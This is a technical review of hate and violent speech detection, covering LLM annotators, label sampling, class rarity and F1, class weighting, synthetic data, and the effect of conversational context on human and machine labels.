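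More hopefully, Piot and colleagues found that the small models that agreed so poorly with human annotators could often still be used to rank classifiers in the right order. They simulated classifiers by taking the human majority labels and flipping a growing share of them at random. They then ranked these classifiers by F1, once against the human labels and once against a model's labels. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For Mistral's Nemo, the best of the three models, tau was at least 0.95 on all three datasets.

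But random flips are the easiest case. If a judge matches the human label on a share *a* of posts, and a simulated classifier flips the human label at random on a share *p*, the two agree on *a* − *p*(2*a* − 1) of posts. When *a* is above one half, agreement falls as *p* rises, so even a mediocre judge would rank the classifiers correctly on accuracy. The experiment used F1, which behaves somewhat differently, but a judge whose labels are unrelated to the human ones still fails. On one dataset, DeepSeek's labels had a kappa of −0.02 with the human majority, and its tau was −0.75, close to a reversed ranking. Real classifiers fail on irony, slurs and unfamiliar dialects, where the judge is likely to fail too, and the simulation excludes these shared errors.

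### How many human labels does it take to catch the problem?

A small sample of human labels can reveal large errors. Kotte recommends comparing a model's labels with 50 to 100 human labels, sampled from each class. In Kotte's experiment, Mistral flagged 60% of the harmless tweets. With 50 harmless tweets, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so the sample would be more than large enough to reject the model.

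The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many human labels. For a judge with an accuracy of 0.87, the margin is 6.6 points with 100 labels, 3.3 with 400 and 2.2 with 900. A team that wants to compare groups needs that many labels for each group.

Checking whether one detector really beats another takes less work. Suppose that, according to the judge, detector A is three percentage points more accurate than detector B, and that they give different labels to 10% of posts. Only these disputed posts need human labels, because on the rest both detectors are right or both are wrong. If the lead is real, A is right on about 65% of the disputed posts. About 90 human labels on disputed posts give an 80% chance of confirming the lead, whereas a random sample would need about 900 posts to include that many.

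Rare classes are the hardest to check. At the 0.29% prevalence of hate in the Twitter audit, a random sample would need about 34,500 tweets to contain 100 hateful ones. Researchers are therefore tempted to check only the tweets the model flags, which reveals its false alarms but not the hateful tweets it missed.

The TikTok study has this weakness because, as the researchers acknowledge, it used one language model to check another. To test whether the Llama filter had wrongly discarded relevant comments, Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 500 of the roughly 252,000 discarded comments. It found no reference to immigration in any of them. Even if people had read the 500 comments and found nothing, up to 0.6% of the discarded comments could have been hostile (3 ÷ 500, the usual 95% limit when a sample contains no cases). That would be about 1,500 missed comments, compared with the 5,651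 that GPT-5.2 flagged in the pool.

The human labels also have to be independent of the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara showed a language model's suggestions to some of their 350 annotators. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. The researchers warn that having people review a model's labels on subjective tasks can affect how accurate the model appears.

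Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, use a design that avoids part of this problem. One person and one model separately decide which claims in posts from a white supremacist forum deserve fact-checking, and a second person settles the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model. The best model agreed with the first person on about 59% of claims, so the second person had to review only about four claims in ten. Nobody rechecks the claims on which the first person and the model agree, so any mistakes they share go uncorrected.

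## Why do classifiers miss calls for violence?

IMSyPP's models do about as well as a second annotator on acceptable and offensive posts, but much worse on violent ones. Kralj Novak and colleagues report these F1 scores for the violent class:

| | Annotators, all posts | Model, training posts | Model, test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
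| Slovenian | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The scores on training posts come from cross-validation. On the test posts, the models each separated violent from non-violent posts with an accuracy of 0.99, but their alphas on the same task were only 0.26 to 0.39.

The annotators' scores come mostly from the enriched training posts, so it is fairer to compare them with the models' scores on those posts. There, the English and Italian models score 0.09 lower than the annotators. The Slovenian model scores 0.37 lower, and its score is the same on both sets of posts.

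### How rarity lowers F1

A classifier's precision depends on its recall (*r*), its false alarm rate (*f*, the share of non-violent posts it flags) and the prevalence of violent posts (*π*). It correctly flags a share *rπ* of all posts and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *π*), so:

precision = *rπ* ÷ (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose a classifier finds 60% of violent posts and flags 0.2% of the others. These are its results on a million posts:

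| Prevalence | Violent posts | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,980 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 | 1,998 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.025% | 250 | 150 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, and one false alarm in 500 harmless posts is already a low rate. The last row uses the prevalence of violent hate speech found in the 2026 Twitter audit.

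The same arithmetic explains much of the English model's fall from 0.46 to 0.30. The training data contained about twice as much violent speech as a random sample. Suppose precision and recall on that data were both 0.46. For every 100 violent comments, the model would flag 100 comments, 46 of them correctly. With half as many violent comments, it would find 23 of 50 and still raise 54 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.36. If the original 0.46 instead combined a recall of 0.60 with lower precision, F1 would fall to 0.33. If it combined a recall of 0.35 with higher precision, F1 would fall to 0.41. Lower prevalence therefore accounts for between 0.05 and 0.13 of the 0.16 drop.

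F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes a task on violent tweets at GermEval, a series of competitions in German language processing. The tweets came mainly from the network of a right-wing extremist group, and 7.2% of the test tweets were violent. The best system's macro-F1 was 0.87. Its published average precision and recall imply that it found 171 of the 241 violent tweets and raised 42 false alarms on the other 3,094, so its F1 for the violent class was 0.75.

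The GermEval system's F1 is nearly twice the 0.39 of IMSyPP's Italian model. But the Italian model labelled only 0.9% of comments violent. At that prevalence, the GermEval system's recall of 0.71 and false alarm rate of 1.4% would give an F1 of 0.44.

Testing a classifier on equal numbers of violent and harmless posts doesn't show how it would perform when violent posts are rare. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, had people label 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and incels.is, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Only 243 posts (0.81%) were violent. They trained and tested a simple word-counting classifier on those 243 and an equal number of harmless posts, and it was right 73.6% of the time. If it makes errors equally often on both kinds, then on all 30,000 posts it would find 179 violent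 ones and flag about 7,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 45 would be correct.

### Do people agree on what is violent?

No classifier could learn to recognize violent posts well if annotators could not agree on which posts were violent. IMSyPP's annotators agreed moderately well. On a second reading, its Slovenian annotators repeated 69% of their own violent labels, and a colleague matched 62%. Because these figures are close, most of the disagreement seems to come from annotators being inconsistent on borderline tweets, and less from lasting differences of opinion between them.

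Agreement was lower in other projects. In GermEval 2025, 88 students and research assistants labelled the tweets, with four annotators to each tweet. Their Fleiss' kappa for the violence task was 0.376. One tweet urged the builders of an unnamed building to use asbestos. Most of its annotators called it violent, but Felser and colleagues point out that the tweet is hard to judge without knowing which building its author meant.

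The three coders in Chen and colleagues' project had a kappa of 0.48 and disagreed on 676 posts. A majority labeled 243 posts violent. Together, these figures imply that all three coders labeled about 200 posts violent, and that exactly one coder did so for about 630 others. The coders agreed on a small number of clear threats but disagreed about a larger number of posts that were hypothetical, exaggerated or joking.

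Agreement falls further when annotators must choose between degrees of extremity. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022), fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected 20,297 passages of extreme speech. None were neutral, so annotators only had to label each one as derogatory, exclusionary (calling for or implying the exclusion of a vulnerable group) or dangerous (having a reasonable chance of triggering harm). A second fact-checker then labelled passages without seeing the first label. The two agreed on 78% of the derogatory passages, 40% of the exclusionary ones and 19% of the dangerous ones. Overall, kappa was 0.23 and alpha 0.24.

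Classifiers miss calls for violence partly because of how dangerous speech is defined. The definition's five conditions include an influential speaker and an audience with grievances, but the second fact-checker saw only the text.

How researchers define violence also changes how much of it they find. Chen and colleagues counted 0.73% of posts on incels.is as violent. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024) reports 15.7% on the same forum, because its definition covered insults and degrading remarks as well as threats.

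This means that an F1 of around 0.6 would be a good result on those posts. It does not explain why IMSyPP's models perform worse than its annotators, since both are judged against labels that follow the same guidelines.

### Too few examples

Kralj Novak and colleagues attribute the missed calls for violence to a shortage of violent training examples, a hypothesis they hold "with high degree of confidence". Evkoski and colleagues give the same reason for the Slovenian model and put violent tweets at about 0.1% of the total, but this is the model's own count, and the published scores suggest it is much too low.

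When two sets of labels disagree on a post, exactly one of them contains an unmatched violent label. It follows that:

average share of violent labels = share of posts in dispute ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

The Slovenian model finds about one in six violent tweets, by an estimate from its accuracy and F1 score. Its accuracy is 0.99 after rounding, so it disagreed with the annotators on at least 0.5% of the test labels. With an F1 of 0.26, the shares of tweets that the model and the annotators labeled violent must average at least 0.34%. The model labels only 0.15% of original tweets violent. If it flagged the same share of the test tweets, the annotators labeled at least 0.5% of them violent, and most of the tweets it flagged were violent. Even if it flagged twice that share, it would find fewer than one in four violent tweets.

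This also explains why the Slovenian score did not fall on the test set. A model with few false alarms loses little precision when violent posts become rarer. The published figures are too coarse to repeat the calculation for the English and Italian models.

Classifiers may miss calls for violence partly because they have few examples to learn from. Violent labels made up 0.7% to 2.0% of the Slovenian data, 1.7% to 2.8% of the English and 2.0% to 3.3% of the Italian. The models' cross-validation scores rise in the same order, from 0.25 for Slovenian to 0.46 for English and 0.53 for Italian, as expected if the number of examples matters. Three datasets are weak evidence, though, especially as the Slovenian one came from Twitter and the others from YouTube.

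The extreme speech data also suggest that classifiers miss a larger share of dangerous passages when the dataset has few of them. A multilingual BERT model found 81% of the dangerous passages from India, where the dataset had 1,361, and none from Germany, where it had 16. But it found 49% in both Kenya and Brazil, although Kenya had 768 and Brazil only 220. Maronikolakis and colleagues call these scores F1, but they must be recall, because a program that always answers "derogatory" scores 100 on that class.

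Rarity cannot be the whole explanation within IMSyPP either. The Slovenian model labelled only 1.1% of original tweets inappropriate, yet its F1 for that class was 0.46, close to the annotators' 0.48.

### Violence has no fixed vocabulary

A network can learn the vulgar words that mark the inappropriate class from a few hundred examples. Violent posts vary much more. The class includes threats, wishes for harm, calls for others to commit violence and the glorification of war crimes, so a few hundred examples may include only a handful of each. The commenter who wanted the Harbour Party's voters tipped into the harbour used no word that is violent in itself. News reports and sports commentary often contain violent words but threaten nobody.

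Chen and colleagues found that their classifiers often missed indirect threats and references that require cultural or historical knowledge. In GermEval 2025, implicit tweets, sarcastic tweets and tweets of only a few words were repeatedly hard to classify. Some of these errors come from missing context.

Patterns that a classifier learns from one dataset transfer only partly to another. When Chen and colleagues trained their classifier on YouTube comments and tested it on their own set of posts, its accuracy was 68.0%, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained it on the posts and tested it on the comments, its accuracy was 72.3%. The loss was greater between countries. A model trained on the Indian passages found 6% of the dangerous passages from Kenya, and one trained on the Kenyan passages found 29% of those from India.

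Distinguishing types of violent speech is harder still. GermEval 2026 divided violent tweets into five classes: the author's own readiness for violence, calls for violence, support, glorification and other. The classes differ more in what the author is doing than in the wording. The winning system, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), had a macro-F1 of 0.55 over these five classes and the harmless one. If its F1 for harmless tweets was about 0.98, its F1 for the violent classes averaged about 0.46.

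### Training and decision rules that favour common classes

Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, summed over all training posts. The loss for each post is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the annotator's label. If 1% of posts are violent, the other 99% dominate the total. A network that has learned nothing about violence can achieve a low loss by giving every post a 1% chance of being violent.

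The decision rule also causes misses. A four-class model normally picks the class with the highest score, so it labels a post that scores 0.40 for violent and 0.55 for offensive as offensive. This rule maximizes accuracy, but it flags too few posts to maximize the violent class's F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of flagged and violent posts. Flagging one more post with a probability *p* of being violent adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator, so F1 rises whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. If its scores are reliable probabilities, a model with an F1 of 0.30 can improve it by flagging every post with a probability above 0.15.

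This fits the Slovenian results, where the model seems to flag far too little. Lowering the threshold requires no new labels, so a team should try it before collecting more data.

### Drift and small test sets

Drift, the change in targets and phrases as new events occur, may have contributed to the English and Italian models' lower F1 on the later test posts, but differences in the prevalence of violent speech account for most of the falls. The Slovenian model's F1 for violent speech was 0.25 on the training tweets and 0.26 on the later ones, even though many of the later tweets were about Covid-19.

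Chance could explain the rest of the gap. By the calculation above, the English test set contains only about 40 to 115 violent comments. Suppose the annotators label 60 comments violent and the model flags 60, 18 of them correctly. F1 is then 0.30, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. The gap between that score and 0.36, the score expected from the change in prevalence, is well within the margin. So is the gap between the English model's 0.30 and the Italian model's 0.39.

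Scores on small classes can mislead developers who are choosing between systems. Steigerwald and colleagues made six submissions to the 2026 violence task. Their cross-validation scores rose from 0.52 to 0.66, but their scores on the hidden test set stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 and tended to fall as the cross-validation scores rose (correlation −0.61). The training data had 27 glorification tweets. If the test set had the same proportion, it contained about seven, and recognising one more of them would raise macro-F1 by about 0.02.

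### Weighting rare examples more heavily

Class weights multiply the loss on each post by a number that is larger for rarer classes. Bullard (2025), in *abullardUR@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, used the common inverse-frequency formula:

weight = total posts ÷ (number of classes × posts in the class)

With 564 violent tweets among 7,783, the weight is 6.9 for violent tweets and 0.54 for the others, so a mistake on a violent tweet adds about 13 times as much to the loss as the same mistake on another tweet. Focal loss also multiplies each post's loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label and γ is a setting that is often 2. A post whose correct label already has a probability of 0.95 adds almost nothing to the loss, so training depends mostly on the difficult posts.

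Bullard fine-tuned a small German network on the violence task and got a macro-F1 of 0.82 with class weights and 0.81 with both class weights and focal loss. *MUTEX* (2026), a study that marks toxic passages in Urdu text, found a similarly small difference, with an F1 of 60.0% for class weights and 59.4% for focal loss. Bullard presents the 0.82 as a 19% improvement over the competition's baseline, but the baseline was a different kind of system, an instructed language model, so the comparison does not show what the weights contributed.

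Class weights add no information about what violent speech looks like. For an ideally trained network, inverse-frequency weights have the same effect as lowering the decision threshold to the class's prevalence. On Bullard's data, the network would flag any tweet with more than a 7% chance of being violent. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would flag any post with more than a 0.1% chance, and false alarms would far outnumber real threats.

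*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested class weights combined with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, on six models and four hate speech datasets. On a dataset of tweets with much implicit hate, macro-F1 fell for the word-counting model and all three BERT-type models (from 0.48 to 0.40 for RoBERTa). It rose for the two large language models (from 0.48 to 0.57 for gpt-oss-20b), but their accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, no model's macro-F1 changed by more than 0.035. The hateful class was much less rare in these datasets than violent posts are on Twitter, so this was an easier test of the method than detecting violent posts would be.

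### More examples, real or synthetic

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find violent posts. If 0.5% of Slovenian tweets are violent, finding 1,000 examples requires labeling about 200,000 random tweets. With two labels per tweet at IMSyPP's pace of 36 seconds per label, that is 4,000 hours of work, more than three times what the whole Slovenian project took. IMSyPP's targeted sampling roughly doubled the yield, halving the labeling time per example. But an older classifier chose the posts, and it tends to find threats similar to those it was trained on.

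GermEval 2025's organisers took 185 comments from a dataset of potentially criminal posts and added them to the violent class. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so almost a quarter of the violent test tweets probably came from that dataset. Posts chosen as likely incitement may be easier to recognise than violent posts in ordinary traffic.

Combining existing datasets takes little effort, but it did not help in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their classifier's accuracy was 73.6% on their own posts and 82.2% on the YouTube comments. On the two together it was 81.0%, almost the same as the average of the separate results weighted by size, 80.9%.

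Language models can also write new training examples. Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FI-CODE@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, asked three models to rewrite each violent training tweet in six styles, including formal, ironic and neutral. They discarded the output of one model, Phi-4, because it mixed too much unstructured commentary into the rewrites. The other two produced 3,354 and 2,751 usable rewrites, compared with 504 real tweets. The resulting system had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on the violence task, below the 0.82 Bullard reached without synthetic tweets. The two systems used different networks, so the gap may not be due to the synthetic tweets. Every rewrite kept its original label, which is probably a weakness because a threat reworded in neutral language may no longer be a threat.

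Steigerwald and colleagues were more cautious. They had GPT-5.4 write new tweets from the class definitions and five real examples, and added at most three synthetic tweets for each real one. Their system won the competition, but they did not measure how much the synthetic tweets helped and say the effect may have been small.

### A separate detector

A model trained only to classify violence doesn't also have to learn to tell acceptable posts from vulgar ones. Steigerwald and colleagues tested two kinds of these specialized models. The first was trained on all the tweets in the violence task, including harmless ones, and did about as well as a model trained on all four of the competition's tasks. The second was trained only on violent tweets, to focus the training on telling the five classes apart. Each final system had nine models vote on every tweet, and in some of the submitted systems,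 three of the nine were of the second kind.

In cross-validation, the systems with these specialists scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on the violence task, compared with 0.57 for the system that eventually won. On the hidden test set, they scored about 0.51 and the winner 0.55. Specialists trained without any harmless tweets cannot label a tweet harmless, so they can push an uncertain case into a violent class. This hurts performance when nearly every tweet is harmless.

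Voting among several models is also slow. Running the nine models one after another took 6 to 13 seconds per tweet, so a million tweets would take a single graphics processor at least ten weeks.

### Instructed language models

A language model given instructions needs no violent training examples, which should help with a rare class. Matter and colleagues ran an early test with GPT-4 on posts from incels.is. Two people sorted 3,028 posts into non-violent, explicitly violent and implicitly violent, with a kappa of 0.69 (0.65 in the paper's abstract). GPT-4's best kappa was 0.54 with one of them and 0.62 with the other. Its macro-F1 was 0.63 and 0.67, compared with 0.77 between the two people.

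GPT-4 labelled 42% of posts violent when each request contained 10 posts, and 18% when each contained 200. The human average was about 30%. Matter and colleagues chose 50 posts per request, which came closest to the human average. Choosing the number this way requires human labels. Where 30% of posts are violent, a model can wrongly flag many posts and still have a good F1.

GermEval's results show how much those false alarms can reduce precision. The 2025 baseline for the violence task was Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter language model given instructions and a few examples. Its published averages imply that it found 223 of the 241 violent tweets, 52 more than the winning system. But it also flagged 489 harmless tweets, or 16% of them, so its precision was 0.31. If 0.1% of tweets were violent, only about one flag in 170 would be correct.

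The best system that year was also a language model, LLäMmlein, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained only on German, but its developers had fine-tuned it on the labelled tweets. In 2026, Steigerwald and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on a single model with 128 billion parameters. On the violence task, fine-tuning beat the best of many automatically generated prompts by 23 points of macro-F1 in cross-validation. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better than all of these and may need fewer examples. A team that wants to use one should measure its false alarm rate on thousands of harmless posts, because a rate that looks negligible on a small test can still produce far more false alarms than there are real threats.

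## What does a classifier miss when it sees only the text?

More training examples and a better threshold cannot fix every error, because the words of a post do not always contain the information needed to label it. Suppose someone comments "Somebody should tip them all into the harbour", and an annotator who reads only those words takes them for a crude joke about some group and labels them offensive. Any one of these facts would change the label:

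| What the text leaves out | What the annotator then learns | New label |
|---|---|---|
| The thread | A neighbour had asked what to do with some broken crab pots | Acceptable |
| The image or video | The video shows volunteers in swimming costumes, lining up for a charity jump off the quay | Acceptable |
| The speaker and the target | The writer is the Harbour Party's candidate, teasing her own campaign team | Acceptable |
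| The audience | The writer posted it in a group that is planning to confront the party's canvassers | Violent |
| The moment | The night before, someone pushed a party volunteer into the water | Violent |

A text-only model receives the same input in all five cases, so it gives the same answer each time. It can only learn which label is most common for those words. How much this matters depends on how many posts are like this one and on whether classifiers use the missing information well when they have it.

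### The same comments with and without the thread

The most careful experiment with human annotators is *Quantifying the impact of context* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022). It used 10,759 English comments and replies from 100 threads under YouTube videos about Covid-19, very probably the same comments as IMSyPP's English test set. The ten annotators were master's students in Ljubljana who had each already labelled about 20,000 English comments with the same four classes.

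In the first round, the annotators read whole threads under each video. Two weeks later, they labelled the same set of comments as isolated texts in random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody received the same comment twice. Because the threads came first, any benefit from practice would have favoured the isolated comments.

The researchers then calculated each annotator's ordinal alpha with the other nine:

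| | Median alpha | Lowest annotator | Highest annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with thread | 0.617 | 0.507 | 0.708 |
| All, without thread | 0.582 | 0.407 | 0.633 |
| Top-level comments, with thread | 0.617 | 0.507 | 0.705 |
| Top-level comments, without thread | 0.607 | 0.390 | 0.645 |
| Replies, with thread | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.711 |
| Replies, without thread | 0.548 | 0.434 | 0.620 |

Eight of the ten annotators agreed more with their colleagues when they could see the thread (p = 0.014). Median agreement rose by 0.052 for replies but only 0.010 for top-level comments, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Replies were harder to label in both rounds, even though they were longer on average (177 characters against 147 for top-level comments). The researchers suspect that replies depend more on what other people have already written.

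Seeing the thread changed the overall shares of labels only slightly. Annotators labelled 71.6% of comments acceptable with the thread and 74.1% without it, and 27.0% offensive with the thread and 24.7% without it. The effect on the violent class was much larger in proportion. Ljubešić and colleagues paired every label from one round with every label on the same comment from the other, giving about 43,000 pairs. The label was violent with the thread and acceptable without it in 62 pairs, and the reverse in 23. Both labels were violent in only 52 pairs.

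About 0.5% of the labels were violent when annotators saw the thread and 0.4% when they did not. Measured against the first-round labels, people who read isolated comments had an F1 of about 0.27 for the violent class (between 0.24 and 0.30, allowing for rounding). The English model from IMSyPP, which also reads isolated comments, had an F1 of 0.30, so its poor score is about what trained people achieve with the same information. The counts are small, and the scarcity of violent posts still matters, but for English the missing thread may explain much of the gap between model and annotators.

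Annotators can judge a comment differently when they see its thread. Without the thread, both annotators judged "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" acceptable. With it, both called the comment violent, because the video it was posted under showed the US president meeting members of Congress. Context can also make a comment seem less harmful. One annotator who saw only the words "Drink disinfectant" and a reference to the president thought the comment encouraged self-harm, while everyone who saw the video's topic recognised the sarcasm.

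Higher agreement does not prove that the labels were better, as Ljubešić and colleagues acknowledge. An angry thread may influence annotators as well as inform them. Both annotators who saw the thread labelled "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" violent, while one of the two who did not see it chose acceptable. The comment appeared in an aggressive discussion on a right-wing populist channel, where it may have been a call to violence. But the annotators may instead have judged the writer by the other comments in the thread.

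### Does context make posts look better or worse?

On YouTube, comments looked slightly worse when read with the thread. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) found the same on Wikipedia's discussion pages in *Toxicity Detection*. They gave 250 random comments to two groups of crowd workers, one of which also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. The groups labeled 13 comments (5.2%) differently. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

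In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), the same pool of crowd workers labeled 8,018 tweets twice, first with the preceding tweets and three months later without them. The share labeled abusive was 18% without context and 10% with it. One tweet that seemed to end a phone call in anger was in fact a joking reply to a friend who was planning a call. The correlation between swearing and the abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

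Menini and colleagues also report that tweets with longer threads behind them were less likely to be labelled abusive, but this was true even when the tweets were read in isolation. Reading the thread lowered the share labelled abusive by about eight percentage points whether one, several or more than five tweets came before, so one previous tweet seems to have had as much effect as a long thread.

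Whether context makes a post seem more or less hostile probably depends on the posts. Many of the tweets contained swearing between people who knew each other, and context showed that they were joking. Wikipedia comments are mostly polite, so context more often showed that polite words were meant as an insult. A text-only classifier would then tend to wrongly flag friendly conversation that contains swearing and to miss hostility in polite conversation.

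The largest effect comes from a dataset built around hate words. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 Reddit comments, each with the comment it answered (the parent). In most pairs, one of the two contained a word from a list of hate terms. Annotators who saw both comments labelled the replies as hate, counter-hate (which challenges someone else's hate) or neutral. When different annotators labelled the replies without seeing the parent, 38.3% of the labels changed. "Found the short guy!" was neutral alone, but hateful as an answer to a man complaining about complaints over aeroplane seats.

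Counter-hate labels changed most when annotators could not see the parent. Of the replies they labelled counter-hate with the parent visible, only 26% got the same label without it, and 19% were labelled hate. A text-only classifier may therefore flag replies that argue against hate speech, just as it may flag posts that quote it.

The figure of 38.3% overstates the effect of context, though, because the two groups of annotators had no members in common. Two people with an alpha of 0.6 on these three classes would disagree on about a quarter of the comments even under identical conditions. Combining up to five people's judgements into each label reduces this noise but does not remove it. Ljubešić and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using the same ten trained people in both rounds.

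### Do classifiers gain as people do?

Researchers have often tried giving classifiers the previous post too, with mixed results. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained a range of classifiers on 20,000 Wikipedia comments and found no evidence that the parent comment and the discussion title improved any of them.

Menini and colleagues trained BERT on their two sets of labels. Its F1 for abusive tweets was 0.83 on the labels made without context and 0.57 on the labels made with context, even though in the second case it could also read the previous tweet. The drop was as large when both datasets had the same number of abusive tweets. This is probably because swear words predicted the first set of labels well and the second set poorly, so the high score partly measured how well BERT recognised swearing. *Putting Context in Context* (2024) later tested models on the labels made with context and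 found that adding the preceding tweets did not significantly improve them. The training set contained only 5,651 tweets, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

Other experiments found that context raised F1 by a few points. In *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, Gao and Huang (2017) gave a classifier for Fox News comments the article's title, the commenter's screen name and other comments in the thread, and F1 rose by 3 to 4 points. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) tested a Spanish version of BERT on replies to newspapers' tweets. Adding the newspaper's tweet raised F1 by an average of 4.2 points.

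In Yu and colleagues' experiment, adding the parent comment raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.61, and from 0.61 to 0.64 with extra training data. The difference they call significant is between the best model that reads the parent and the weakest one that doesn't. They report no significant difference between 0.58 and 0.61. Of the corrected errors they examined, 48% involved replies that gave too little information on their own and 19% involved sarcasm or irony.

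*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gains from adding the parent post on a large collection of replies to tweets, but its reference labels came from Perspective, Jigsaw's automatic toxicity scorer. According to *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Perspective was trained on labels from people who had not seen the parent post. The gains therefore show that the parent post helps to predict Perspective's score, but they are weak evidence that it helps a classifier to interpret the reply.

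For *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) collected 7,388 English and Danish replies with the posts they answered. They trained four pretrained networks to decide whether a reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the post it answered. They trained one version of each network on the reply alone and another on both posts.

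| F1 | Hateful replies, reply only | Hateful replies, both posts | Average of three tasks, reply only | Average of three tasks, both posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.813 | 0.816 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.806 | 0.786 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.790 | 0.793 |

Dencker and colleagues call the improvements "marginal and inconsistent", which overstates the benefit for hateful replies. The parent helped one network slightly, made almost no difference to another and hurt the other two. Most of the small gains in the average came from judging agreement, which by definition depends on the parent. If the researchers tested on the fifth of the data they held back from training, it contained only about 225 hateful replies, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. The fall from 0.55 to 0.37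 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Why the gains are small

One reason is that the parent comment rarely changes the correct label. Suppose it does so for 5% of comments, as on Wikipedia, and the test has 1,000 comments. A classifier that reads the parent might correct 20 of the 50 affected labels. If the longer input also makes it mislabel 10 of the other 950, the net gain is one percentage point, which a significance test would probably not distinguish from chance. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* supports this explanation. Adding the parent clearly reduced Perspective's error only on posts whose toxicity rating had changed noticeably when people saw the parent. An average over all posts hides this gain, even though those posts may be the ones that matter to a moderator.

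The parent comment may also be the wrong context to add. Ljubešić and colleagues found that the most serious disagreements, over whether a comment was acceptable or violent, usually depended on the topic of the video and the tone of the whole discussion. A model that receives only the previous comment would miss the topic and tone too. The 4.2-point gain from adding newspapers' tweets, which set the topic, is consistent with this, but Yu and colleagues found no benefit from adding the discussion title.

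Most of these experiments also used fairly small networks trained on a few thousand examples. Large language models can read a whole thread at once and need fewer labeled examples. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) reports that one such system, given the surrounding conversation, beat classifiers trained mainly on public posts. The systems differed in model type, training data and context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context. A fair test would run the same strong model on the same posts with and without the thread, and score both runs against labels from people who had read the thread.

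Information about the author has helped less than the conversation has. Alharthi and colleagues found that details of the accounts did not contribute to their classifiers, but they cite a study of more than 200,000 tweets about the 2017 London Bridge attack, in which a classifier that used only metadata, such as the number of retweets and the length of the text, reached an F1 of 0.92. That classifier may have learned the features of one event, and retweet counts are available only after a tweet has spread. Using author information also raises a fairness problem, since a classifier may flag one person's post and pass another person's identical post because of who they are. Sometimes that is right, as with the candidate who teases her own team, but an account's age or number of followers is poor evidence that a post is a joke.

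### Implicit hate

Implicit hate speech expresses hostility through irony, euphemism, stereotypes or coded terms rather than slurs or open threats. Suppose people in the Harbour Party's town have started calling immigrants "gulls". "Too many gulls on the quay this summer" is then an insult that contains no hostile word.

Understanding the sentence partly requires general knowledge, which a text-only model can have. If the code word is common enough, it may have appeared in the model's training text, or developers can supply an explanation. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests the second approach by having a language model write background information about each post, which a classifier then receives with the post. But knowing the code word is not always enough, because a birdwatcher could write the same sentence about gulls,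 and only the account, the thread or the audience would distinguish the two.

Only 30.4% of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025 fully addressed implicit hate, according to a review summarised in Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). A good overall score may therefore come mainly from explicit insults, which are easier to find. Six of the studies combined a language model with a structured source of knowledge.

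### Memes and video

Often neither the picture nor the words in a hateful meme are hateful alone. "Return to sender" is harmless over a picture of a parcel but hostile over a picture of a family in an airport's arrivals hall. The standard benchmark, Hateful Memes, contains about 10,000 memes, including "benign confounders" designed to defeat any model that uses only the text or only the image.

Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, have improved on this benchmark with training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, report these accuracies:

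| System | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters, instructions only | 63.1% |
| Same model, trained to explain and then label | 67.0% |
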